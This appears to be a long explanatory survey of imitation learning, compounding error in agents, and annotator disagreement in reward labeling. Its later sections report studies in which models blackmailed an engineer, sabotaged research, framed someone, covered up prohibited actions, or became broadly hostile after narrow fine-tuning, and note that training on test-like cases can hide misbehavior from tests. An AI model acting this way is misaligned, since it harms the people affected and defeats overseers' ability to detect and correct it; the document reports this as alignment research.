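2. At the start of round i, choose a probability βᵢ. At each step of the task, the demonstrator acts with probability βᵢ, and the current policy acts otherwise. In the first round β₁ is normally 1, so the demonstrator does everything.
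3. Run the task this way several times and record every situation that comes up.
4. Have the demonstrator label each recorded situation with the action she would take in it.
5. Add these pairs of situations and actions to the dataset, and keep all the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning, and return to line 2.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever policy does best on validation runs.

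In the simplest version, βᵢ is zero after the first round, so the policy chooses every action, including the bad ones, and the demonstrator only says what she would have done.

The guarantee depends on how well the demonstrator can recover from the policy's mistakes. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the agent handles the first part of a task and the demonstrator finishes it. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u, and it adds something only if the agent errs at that step. After T such moves the agent is doing the whole task, and the total extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most

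uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the lowest average error that any one policy could achieve on all the situations collected. This version of the result assumes unlimited runs in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

If the agent has opened the wrong order, a support worker can close it and open the right one, so u is perhaps two steps. But if the agent has sent money to the wrong account, the worker may be unable to get it back, and DAgger can't teach the agent a recovery that the demonstrator can't perform. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than for ordinary behavior cloning.

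Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering. Adding more of the person's own laps did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell after fifteen rounds. An earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, still produced about two falls per lap after twenty rounds.

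The same pattern appeared in a Super Mario game. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often got stuck there, and more expert data did not help. Training with DAgger included many such moments, and the policy learned to get free. The best version covered about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

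The method needs many labels. A lap of the racing game has about 1,000 steering decisions, at five per second, so labeling twenty laps at game speed would take a little over an hour. Steps in office work take longer to judge. At ten seconds each, labeling 20,000 decisions by a refund agent would take a support worker about 56 hours. The Mario experiment needed 100,000 labels, but a planning program with full access to the game's internal state supplied them instead of a person. With a limited number of runs per round, the formal guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to T², or perhaps to T under a sharper analysis, though the games needed far fewer.

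### When a longer task does not make imitation harder

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for involving demonstrators repeatedly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, ordinary cloning can avoid any dependence on task length.

Their result concerns cloning with log loss, the method used to train language models. The penalty for each recorded step is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a low total penalty means the policy gives whole recordings a high probability.

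The strongest version of the theorem has four assumptions. Some policy that the model could learn must match the demonstrator exactly. The demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation. The model must use shared parameters for all the steps, as language models do, so that a longer task doesn't require learning a separate policy for each step. And the total payoff for the task must stay within a fixed range R, however long the task is. With n complete demonstrations, the expected shortfall compared with the demonstrator is then at most

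8R × log(2M/δ)/n

where M is the number of policies the model can choose among and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon doesn't appear. As an illustration, take a million candidate policies, a payoff between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence. About 1,400 demonstrations are then enough to keep the shortfall below 0.1, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. (A neural network has vastly more than a million possible policies, so the example shows the form of the guarantee and not a realistic number of recordings.)

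The proof uses the chance that the agent departs from the demonstrator's behavior at any point in the task. The agent's run and the demonstrator's run are identical up to the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same in the demonstrator's situations as in the agent's own. A policy that rarely departs anywhere in a whole recording will therefore rarely depart in use, and errors can compound only after a departure.

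Ross and Bagnell's result is compatible with that of Foster and colleagues because the two hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and let the task get longer. At a rate of 0.001, about 10% of 100-step runs contain a mistake, and about 63% of 1,000-step runs do. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of complete demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, and under their assumptions the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run doesn't rise with length. If mistakes are spread evenly over the task, the error rate per step must therefore fall as the task gets longer. When the payoff can grow with every step, their bound on the shortfall in payoff does grow, but only in proportion to the task's length.

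They checked the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, training on demonstrations by programs that had learned the tasks through trial and error. As the tasks got longer, the shortfall stayed the same for the robot and fell slightly in the Atari game. In a simpler experiment with text, the shortfall depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

The theorem also applies to groups of demonstrators. If several people would act differently in the same situation, and nothing in the model's input identifies whom it is copying, the group is equivalent to one demonstrator who acts partly at random. The theorem's bound on the shortfall then generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. How many extra recordings are needed depends on how much the random choices affect the outcome. If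 two drivers pass an obstacle on different sides and both arrive safely, the difference between them adds nothing to the number needed. But a support team in which one worker grants refunds that another refuses may need considerably more recordings than one consistent person, if the outcome depends on the refund.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no interactive method such as DAgger can improve on cloning in every case. They note that DAgger might still help in practice, for example when there is a mismatch between the model and the demonstrator.

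### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

That mismatch is called misspecification. It means no policy the model could learn would match the demonstrator exactly, however much data it had. The model may be too small, or the demonstrator may use information the model doesn't receive. For example, a support worker may remember yesterday's phone call with a customer, while the agent receives only the ticket.

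Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that length matters again in this case. They measured the squared distance between the agent's whole runs and the demonstrator's. If the best available policy has a distance of ε², cloning with log loss can produce a policy whose distance is about T times as large, up to the maximum possible distance. Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem, because any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including interactive methods, can suffer a factor of this size. The recordings contain enough information to avoid it, and a statistical method can do so, but it is impractical to compute. For one simple family of models, they proved that no efficient method can come close to that method's accuracy, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

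An experiment in *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that this may be the more important cause in practice. The researchers trained programs to control simulated walking bodies, including a dog and a humanoid. The expert received the body's exact state, while the imitating policy received only the last three observations, which did not fully reveal that state. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the rewards so that length alone would not change the total. The shortfall of the cloned policies rose strongly with the horizon. It rose less with DAgger, probably because the expert could show how to recover.

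Foster and colleagues found little dependence on length in similar tasks where the model could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification, where the model can't represent the expert, may be a more fundamental source of the problem than a shortage of data. The two papers used different setups, so other differences may have contributed, but the explanation fits the theory. It also matters when deciding how many people to hire. If a support worker's decisions depend on phone calls that the agent can't see, collecting another thousand of her tickets or hiring ten more workers won't solve the problem, but adding a note of each call to the ticket might.

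### When actions are continuous

A support agent chooses from a limited set of actions, and a language model from a fixed list of tokens, so either can match a demonstrator exactly. A robot arm's movements can take any value, so it will nearly always differ slightly from the demonstrator at the first step. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues depends on a low chance of any departure, so it is not useful here. The T²ε bound is not useful either if every inexact movement counts as an error.

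The error over a long task depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If deviations shrink by 10% per step, the total error never exceeds a centimeter, even with a new millimeter added at every step. If they grow by 10% per step, a single millimeter becomes almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that imitation can be unsafe even in a system where deviations die out by themselves. In the paper's setting, the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, whether the demonstrator is steering or nobody is. The demonstrator's behavior is smooth and predictable, and the learned policy is smooth, has no memory, and doesn't vary its randomness with the situation. For every method that trains such a policy on the demonstrator's recordings alone, there are tasks in which the policy's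 error in use exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The proof uses two possible worlds that fit the recordings equally well. The steering that keeps either world stable makes deviations grow in the other. Not steering would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. Any policy that imitates the demonstrator closely will be unstable in at least one of the worlds, because its own corrections there enlarge deviations. In a simulation of such a system, not steering caused larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and it eventually did better than every learned policy the researchers tried.

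If the system is unstable without steering, exponential error growth can be unavoidable for any policy that learns only from ordinary demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. The result for stable systems also does not always hold for policies with memory or more complicated randomness.

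### Committing to several actions, and adding noise

Action chunking, already common in robotics, is one such way to avoid exponential error growth, and it requires no change to the recordings. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, say eight, and carries them all out before taking a new observation. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth whenever the system is stable without steering. During a chunk, the policy does not react to its own deviations, so they have time to fade.

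Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions during recording when a system is stable only while the demonstrator steers. A driver whose wheel jerks slightly now and then has to steer back to the middle of the lane, and the recording shows how she does it. The researchers proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, and it doesn't require going back to the demonstrator for labels, which DAgger does. On a simulated running animal, simple noise worked about as well as the interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use for training.

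The drawback of chunking is that a robot in the middle of a chunk can't respond to anything unexpected. Researchers also disagree about why chunking helps. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps mainly by limiting compounding error. Their alternative explanation is that demonstrators have a memory and the usual robot policy has almost none. A person may pause before inserting a part, but a policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may never start moving again. A long chunk gets the robot past the pause because it also includes the movements that follow.

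In the main test, a simulated robot picked up a table leg and screwed it into a tabletop. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they executed actions in chunks of moderate length, while those trained on a script with no memory did best when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignments to the script, chunking helped again.

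They then tested whether two ways of reducing compounding error would also remove the need for chunks. One was to train on more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless script did best with chunks of four actions, so compounding error did matter when data was scarce. Between 200 and 1,000, the best chunk length changed only slightly.

The other was a version of DAgger with human intervention. A person watched the failed runs and marked when to step in during each one. The researchers reset the simulation to that moment and recorded a correction from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections barely changed the best chunk length for the memoryless script, and didn't noticeably change it for the script with memory. The corrections fixed many ordinary failures, such as missed insertions. But the robot still kept hovering and realigning the leg, perhaps because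 the corrections also depended on things the policy could not remember.

Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with memory, a policy that was given 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time had a 93.2% success rate, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The gain was small, but the policy with the longer memory could also react faster. In two real-world tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, extending the memory from two frames to eight raised the success rate and reduced the best chunk length from eight actions to two.

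These results show that compounding error is not the main reason for chunking, at least in this task and with a moderate amount of data. Compounding error may still be important, since the corrections improved the robot's work even where they didn't change the best chunk length. Zhang and colleagues had found a task in which long chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too little data or an unreliable expert explains that result. Their own explanation for why chunking helps is a form of misspecification, since a policy without memory cannot represent a demonstrator who has memory.

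### Recordings of recovery and the number of demonstrators

People who record their best work usually leave out what an agent most needs when it goes wrong. *RaC* (2025), a method for training robots on long tasks, divides what's missing into recoveries and corrections. A recovery brings the robot back to a familiar position without making progress on the task, as when it backs away from a badly gripped shirt. A correction shows how to complete the step from there. Earlier methods mostly collected corrections. *RaC* also has people demonstrate many recoveries, so that the robot can try again. Retrying takes longer but leads to fewer failures overall. If attempts were independent and each failed 20% of the time, three in a row would all fail only 0.8% of the time, but attempts by the same policy are not independent. Retrying can also turn into a loop, as it did for the robot that kept realigning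 its table leg.

The worked example shows how much recovery helps. In a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.001, an agent that never recovers gets 368 steps wrong on average. Halving its error rate reduces that to 213. If the agent instead keeps the same error rate but learns to recover within ten steps, it gets about 10 wrong. To do as well without recovery, it would have to make mistakes one fiftieth as often. That would take roughly fifty times as many flawless recordings, since the error rate falls at best in inverse proportion to their number.

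One demonstrator who shows how to recover can therefore be more useful than many who don't. In DAgger and similar methods, the agent produces the mistakes, so a single support worker who reviews its runs will see the ones it commonly makes. Ten workers recording clean tickets may never see them. Adding reviewers divides the labor but doesn't by itself introduce new kinds of situations, and it makes the labels less consistent if the reviewers would recover in different ways.

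Some recoveries need not come from a person. *PGDG* (2026), a method for two-armed robots, starts from a single demonstration and generates recoveries around it, using a physics simulator to check that they would work. Office work has no comparable simulator for situations such as dealing with an angry customer, although developers are trying similar corrections with language-model agents.

The best performer may not be the best teacher, either. Song and colleagues trained several expert programs, each with a different amount of random noise in its movements, and had policies imitate them in an environment with a fixed amount of noise. Some experts trained with more noise produced better imitators than the expert trained with exactly that amount, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Those experts' actions were easier to predict from what the imitator could observe.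 Similarly, a support worker who follows a plain routine and writes down her reasons might be a better model for an agent than a more skilled colleague who works from memory.

No demonstrator can show how to recover from a mistake that can't be undone. If a payment can't be reversed, the useful recording shows a worker who notices that the name on the account doesn't match and stops to check before sending the money.

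## How language-model agents behave beyond what demonstrators showed

Most measurements of compounding error come from robots, games and simulated bodies. A language-model agent can also drift in a way a racing kart can't, because its input at each step includes everything it has written so far. If the refund agent wrongly assumes at the second message that the customer wants a replacement, that assumption stays in the conversation and influences every later reply, even if the agent hasn't changed the order yet.

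### Wrong guesses that stay in the conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and calling other programs, and split each into short pieces. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. As a check, they also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, more than 200,000 conversations in total.

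When the models received the pieces of an instruction together in a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it lost little information. When the pieces were spread over several turns, the models scored 39% lower on average. On the task closest to an agent's work, calling other programs, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%. In a smaller experiment, two models had the same problem even with only two pieces.

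Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to give a full answer based on assumptions before they had the facts, then build on that answer when the user supplied the facts. On four of the tasks, repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% when it was given the complete instruction.

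The models weren't told that more information was coming. A store could avoid some of the problem with a form that collects the order number, the item and the complaint before the agent starts. Demonstrations that show a worker asking for the order number instead of guessing could also help, but the experiment didn't test any training.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Simple calculations of compounding error assume that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether that is true of language models.

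Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn, it gets one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn then fell. Even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

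To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect after a history of correct answers, so the length of the conversation alone did not explain their errors. They made more errors as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

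Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly rather than to continue the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns from their input may have helped. Telling models to recheck their earlier work did not reliably fix the problem. Deleting the oldest turns helped, but a refund agent may need to remember what the customer said at the start.

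Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household chores. These figures are rough because people can disagree about which step in such tasks was the mistake.

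Reasoning didn't help in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, where the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were also about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. A model that reasons can redo a sum from numbers it has, but it can't work out an order number that the customer hasn't mentioned.

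Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Self-conditioning has probably become less of a problem since then, because the reasoning models Sinha and colleagues tested for it didn't show it, and most leading agents now reason before they act. There is less reason to think the effect of receiving a request in pieces has shrunk, but the 39% figure doesn't show how large that effect is in models from late 2026.

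### Correcting the situations a model reaches

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an agent drifts from the expert it imitates. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two smaller models trained on recordings of it fixing software bugs. The researchers ran all three on the same ten bugs, used another model to turn each run's history into a list of numbers representing its content, and calculated the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising. This confirms that the students ended up in situations the recordings didn't cover, though distance alone doesn't prove harm, since two good programmers can take different routes to the same fix.

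DAgger deals with such drift by having the expert label every situation the student reaches. Lauffer and colleagues adapted the idea to language models as follows:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a random point in the first 30 turns, the expert takes over, with the whole history in front of it, and finishes the job.
3. Automatic tests check the repaired program, and the researchers discard the run if it fails.
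4. The student trains on the expert's turns only.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found the bug, fixed it and tested the fix. Because the expert finishes the task, the researchers can judge the correction by its result, which they couldn't do with DAgger's single-step labels. But the method loses DAgger's mathematical guarantee.

The table shows the results for the larger student, which has 32 billion parameters, on a standard set of 500 software problems.

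| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, but also training on the student's own turns | 31.8% |
| The same, but keeping runs with many repeated actions | 36.4% |

The 1,922 examples that were half corrections helped the student more than 3,000 ordinary demonstrations did. Including the student's own turns removed nearly all the benefit, even though all those runs had ended in a working program. Runs in which an agent kept repeating itself made up less than 4% of the data, but keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points. In a smaller student, keeping them lowered the score to 11%, below the 13.3% it had before this training. A refund agent could also get worse if the store trained it on every ticket that ended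 well, including those in which the agent opened the same record twenty times.

The expert in this experiment was another AI model, but a person could do the same work. If each takeover lasted ten minutes, one support worker could make 961 corrections in about 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. She would probably have to repeat this, because as the student improves, it stops making the mistakes she corrected and makes others. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains a model to write tests for chip designs, divides training into stages so that the data keeps up with these changes.

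In on-policy distillation, which the company Thinking Machines Lab described in October 2025, the stronger model never takes over. The student writes a complete answer, and the stronger model, called the teacher, calculates how probable it would have found each token. The penalty for a token is

log(probability the student gave it) − log(probability the teacher gives it)

If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is about 3.9, and if they agree, it is zero. Training lowers the average penalty over the student's own text, so the student gets feedback on every token it writes, including in attempts that go wrong. In Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models, this method raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% and took about ten times as much computing time. A person can't be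 the teacher, because nobody can state a probability for every token. People influence the student only through what the teacher has already learned from them.

Researchers disagree about whether imitation prepares a model for unfamiliar tasks as well as reinforcement learning does. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, compared the two on a navigation task and a card game, changing the rules after training. In the navigation task, the model learned with compass directions and then had to use left and right. Further training by imitation cut its accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that much of this kind of failure came from using the same fixed instructions in every training example. When the instructions varied and the examples included worked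 reasoning, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score the result. A program can check directions or a sum, but a score for how generous an agent is with an angry customer has to come from people's judgments or a model of them.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Examples that seem to teach only a skill can also change how an agent treats people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

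In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples behaved normally. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's behavior. The broad effect was also weaker with only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the amount of training the same.

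Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would improve a model's behavior broadly. They started with fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They had Claude generate several kinds of training data and measured how often the trained model still misbehaved.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas |
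|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right action every time but had only a small effect. Adding ethical reasoning to the replies had a much larger effect. The advice data contained only conversations in which a person asked for help, yet it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about 1/28 as much text. Claude drafted each reply in the advice data and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Misbehavior was 19% without the rewriting, so the advice also had to be good.

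Training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did better. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. A developer who trains on cases like the test may therefore improve the score but no longer be able to rely on the test to reveal misbehavior.

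In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were aimed at blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers think Claude 4 models misbehaved mainly because nearly all of their safety training consisted of chats without tools, so when the models had to act as agents, they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, safety training worked somewhat better when the chats included more varied instructions and tool descriptions, even though the model never needed the tools.

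### How far such training carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changes its behavior. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI describes these results as early and negative, but remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

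The conflict with Anthropic's results may come from the training that followed. When Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasted, they used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which could have reinforced what the model learned from the documents. General training in reasoning would be less likely to do so. The two companies also used different documents and models, which could explain the conflict instead.

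Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate a third approach, in which OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. They succeeded on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, where the training improved behavior in areas it had not covered and made it harder to give the model a bad character. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

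When developers can measure a fault well, they may be able to correct it beyond the cases they test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, and a store can't rely on having a test for every way its agent might mistreat a customer.

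Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic in general. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. His assessment is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the methods that worked best out of many the team tried. Together, they suggest that good training can carry over to new situations, but that a developer shouldn't assume it has without testing the model in situations quite unlike the training data.

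### Which explanation the examples support

A simple model may help explain why some small sets of examples carry over and others don't. Suppose the recordings from the refund desk always show the worker escalating when the amount is over the limit, and the customers in those recordings are also always angry. The agent could learn "escalate large refunds" or "escalate angry customers." Both rules fit every recording equally well. By Bayes' rule,

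odds after the examples = odds before × (how probable rule A makes the examples ÷ how probable rule B makes them)

Suppose the model's earlier training favors rule B by three to one over rule A, the correct rule about large refunds. Each existing recording is equally probable under both rules, so even a thousand of them leave the odds at three to one for the wrong rule. Suppose one new recording shows the worker escalating a polite customer's large refund, and is 20 times as probable under rule A. The odds become 20 to 3 in favor of rule A, a probability of 87%. A note in which the worker writes "over the limit, so Finance has to approve it" could have the same effect.

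Recording the polite customer would help, even if only one worker did it. Ten workers who recorded only angry customers would not help, because a larger group would be useful only if its members met different customers or gave different reasons.

Betley's control experiment is consistent with this, since the same code had a different effect when the user's request gave an innocent reason for it. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar effect in the opposite direction. Training on good replies reduced misbehavior more when the replies followed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve the AI's goals. This may be because obedience can't explain a decent reply to a ruthless instruction, so the AI's own character is the more likely explanation.

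The experiments show that context and stated reasons can change what a model learns from much the same behavior. The idea that the model chooses between explanations of that behavior is an inference, since nobody in these studies observed it doing so and training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Better reasoning in the examples may also have helped in another way, such as by giving the model a routine for thinking through a dilemma. None of the studies varied the number of human authors while keeping the content the same, so they can't show how much the number matters by itself.

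If the inference is right, a few demonstrators can greatly influence how agents behave through the reasons they write down, even when those reasons are mistaken. A support worker who explains every refused refund with "customers like this usually lie" could teach the agent to distrust people in situations unrelated to refunds.

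## What a single reward model does when labelers disagree

One support worker may write that customers "usually lie" while a colleague believes nearly all of them. If both label the agent's replies, the reward model still gives each reply only one score. How much that matters depends on how often labelers disagree and why.

### How much labelers disagree

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that dataset creators commonly collect three to five labels per item and merge them into one before releasing the data, so most datasets can't show how labelers disagreed. By the arithmetic behind Condorcet's theorem, if 30% of all potential labelers would call a reply unsafe, a large team voting by majority will almost always label it safe. Adding labelers makes the merged label a better measure of the majority's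 view, but it also removes the minority's view more completely.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) records every judgment that 123 people in the United States made about the same 350 chatbot conversations. The users in those conversations had been trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a judgment of "unsafe". The researchers dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, such as those who gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 raters' judgments were just over 60% "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

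In-house safety experts labeled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Hiring more raters of the same kind would therefore estimate the raters' standard more precisely without bringing the estimate closer to the experts' standard. Whether that is a fault depends on what the raters are there to do, which is the question Coyne raises.

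In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between countries by asking 4,309 people in 21 countries to each rate how offensive 40 English-language social media comments were. They grouped the countries into eight regions. Agreement among people from the same region was only 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier raters, so ordinary support tickets would presumably divide people less.

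Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes and feminism offensive, while most raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the regions centered on India and China did not.

### Four sources of disagreement

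Labelers may disagree because the task is unclear, because of their state at the time, because they differ as individuals, or because they belong to groups with different experiences. Clearer instructions can help when the task is unclear, but they can't resolve disagreements between people who understand the task and want different things.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much the form of the task matters. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies in two formats, with two students per pair. In one, they rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose one or neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

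When choosing directly between two replies, two students gave the same answer 59% of the time. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with someone else in the same format. Few pairs of replies caused strong disagreement in both formats, which suggests that the disagreement depended more on the task than on the replies. But the students did the two tasks at different times, so some may have changed their minds.

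A labeler's state could also have a more systematic effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress or distress might shift what labelers prefer. They propose a way to test this but haven't measured an effect. If labelers have bad days at different times, the effects should largely cancel out over many labels. But suppose a whole team reads abusive messages every morning and compares refund replies every afternoon. If the messages make everyone prefer curt replies, averaging won't remove the shift.

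Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, estimated the role of stable differences between people using a larger DICES dataset, with 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. Their simplest statistical model gave each rater a personal tendency to call conversations unsafe and each conversation its own level of risk, which together explained 58.8% of the variation in judgments. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

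Demographics may still matter despite the small increase, because the personal tendencies in the simplest model already included whatever raters from the same group had in common. On their own, the demographic variables and the phase explained about 28%, but the phase was linked to the largest differences, so the share due to demographics is probably much lower. Race alone made little difference on average, but some combinations of race and gender mattered. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

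An average over all conversations can also hide a sharp difference between groups of raters on one of them. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Of 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans may explain the gap.

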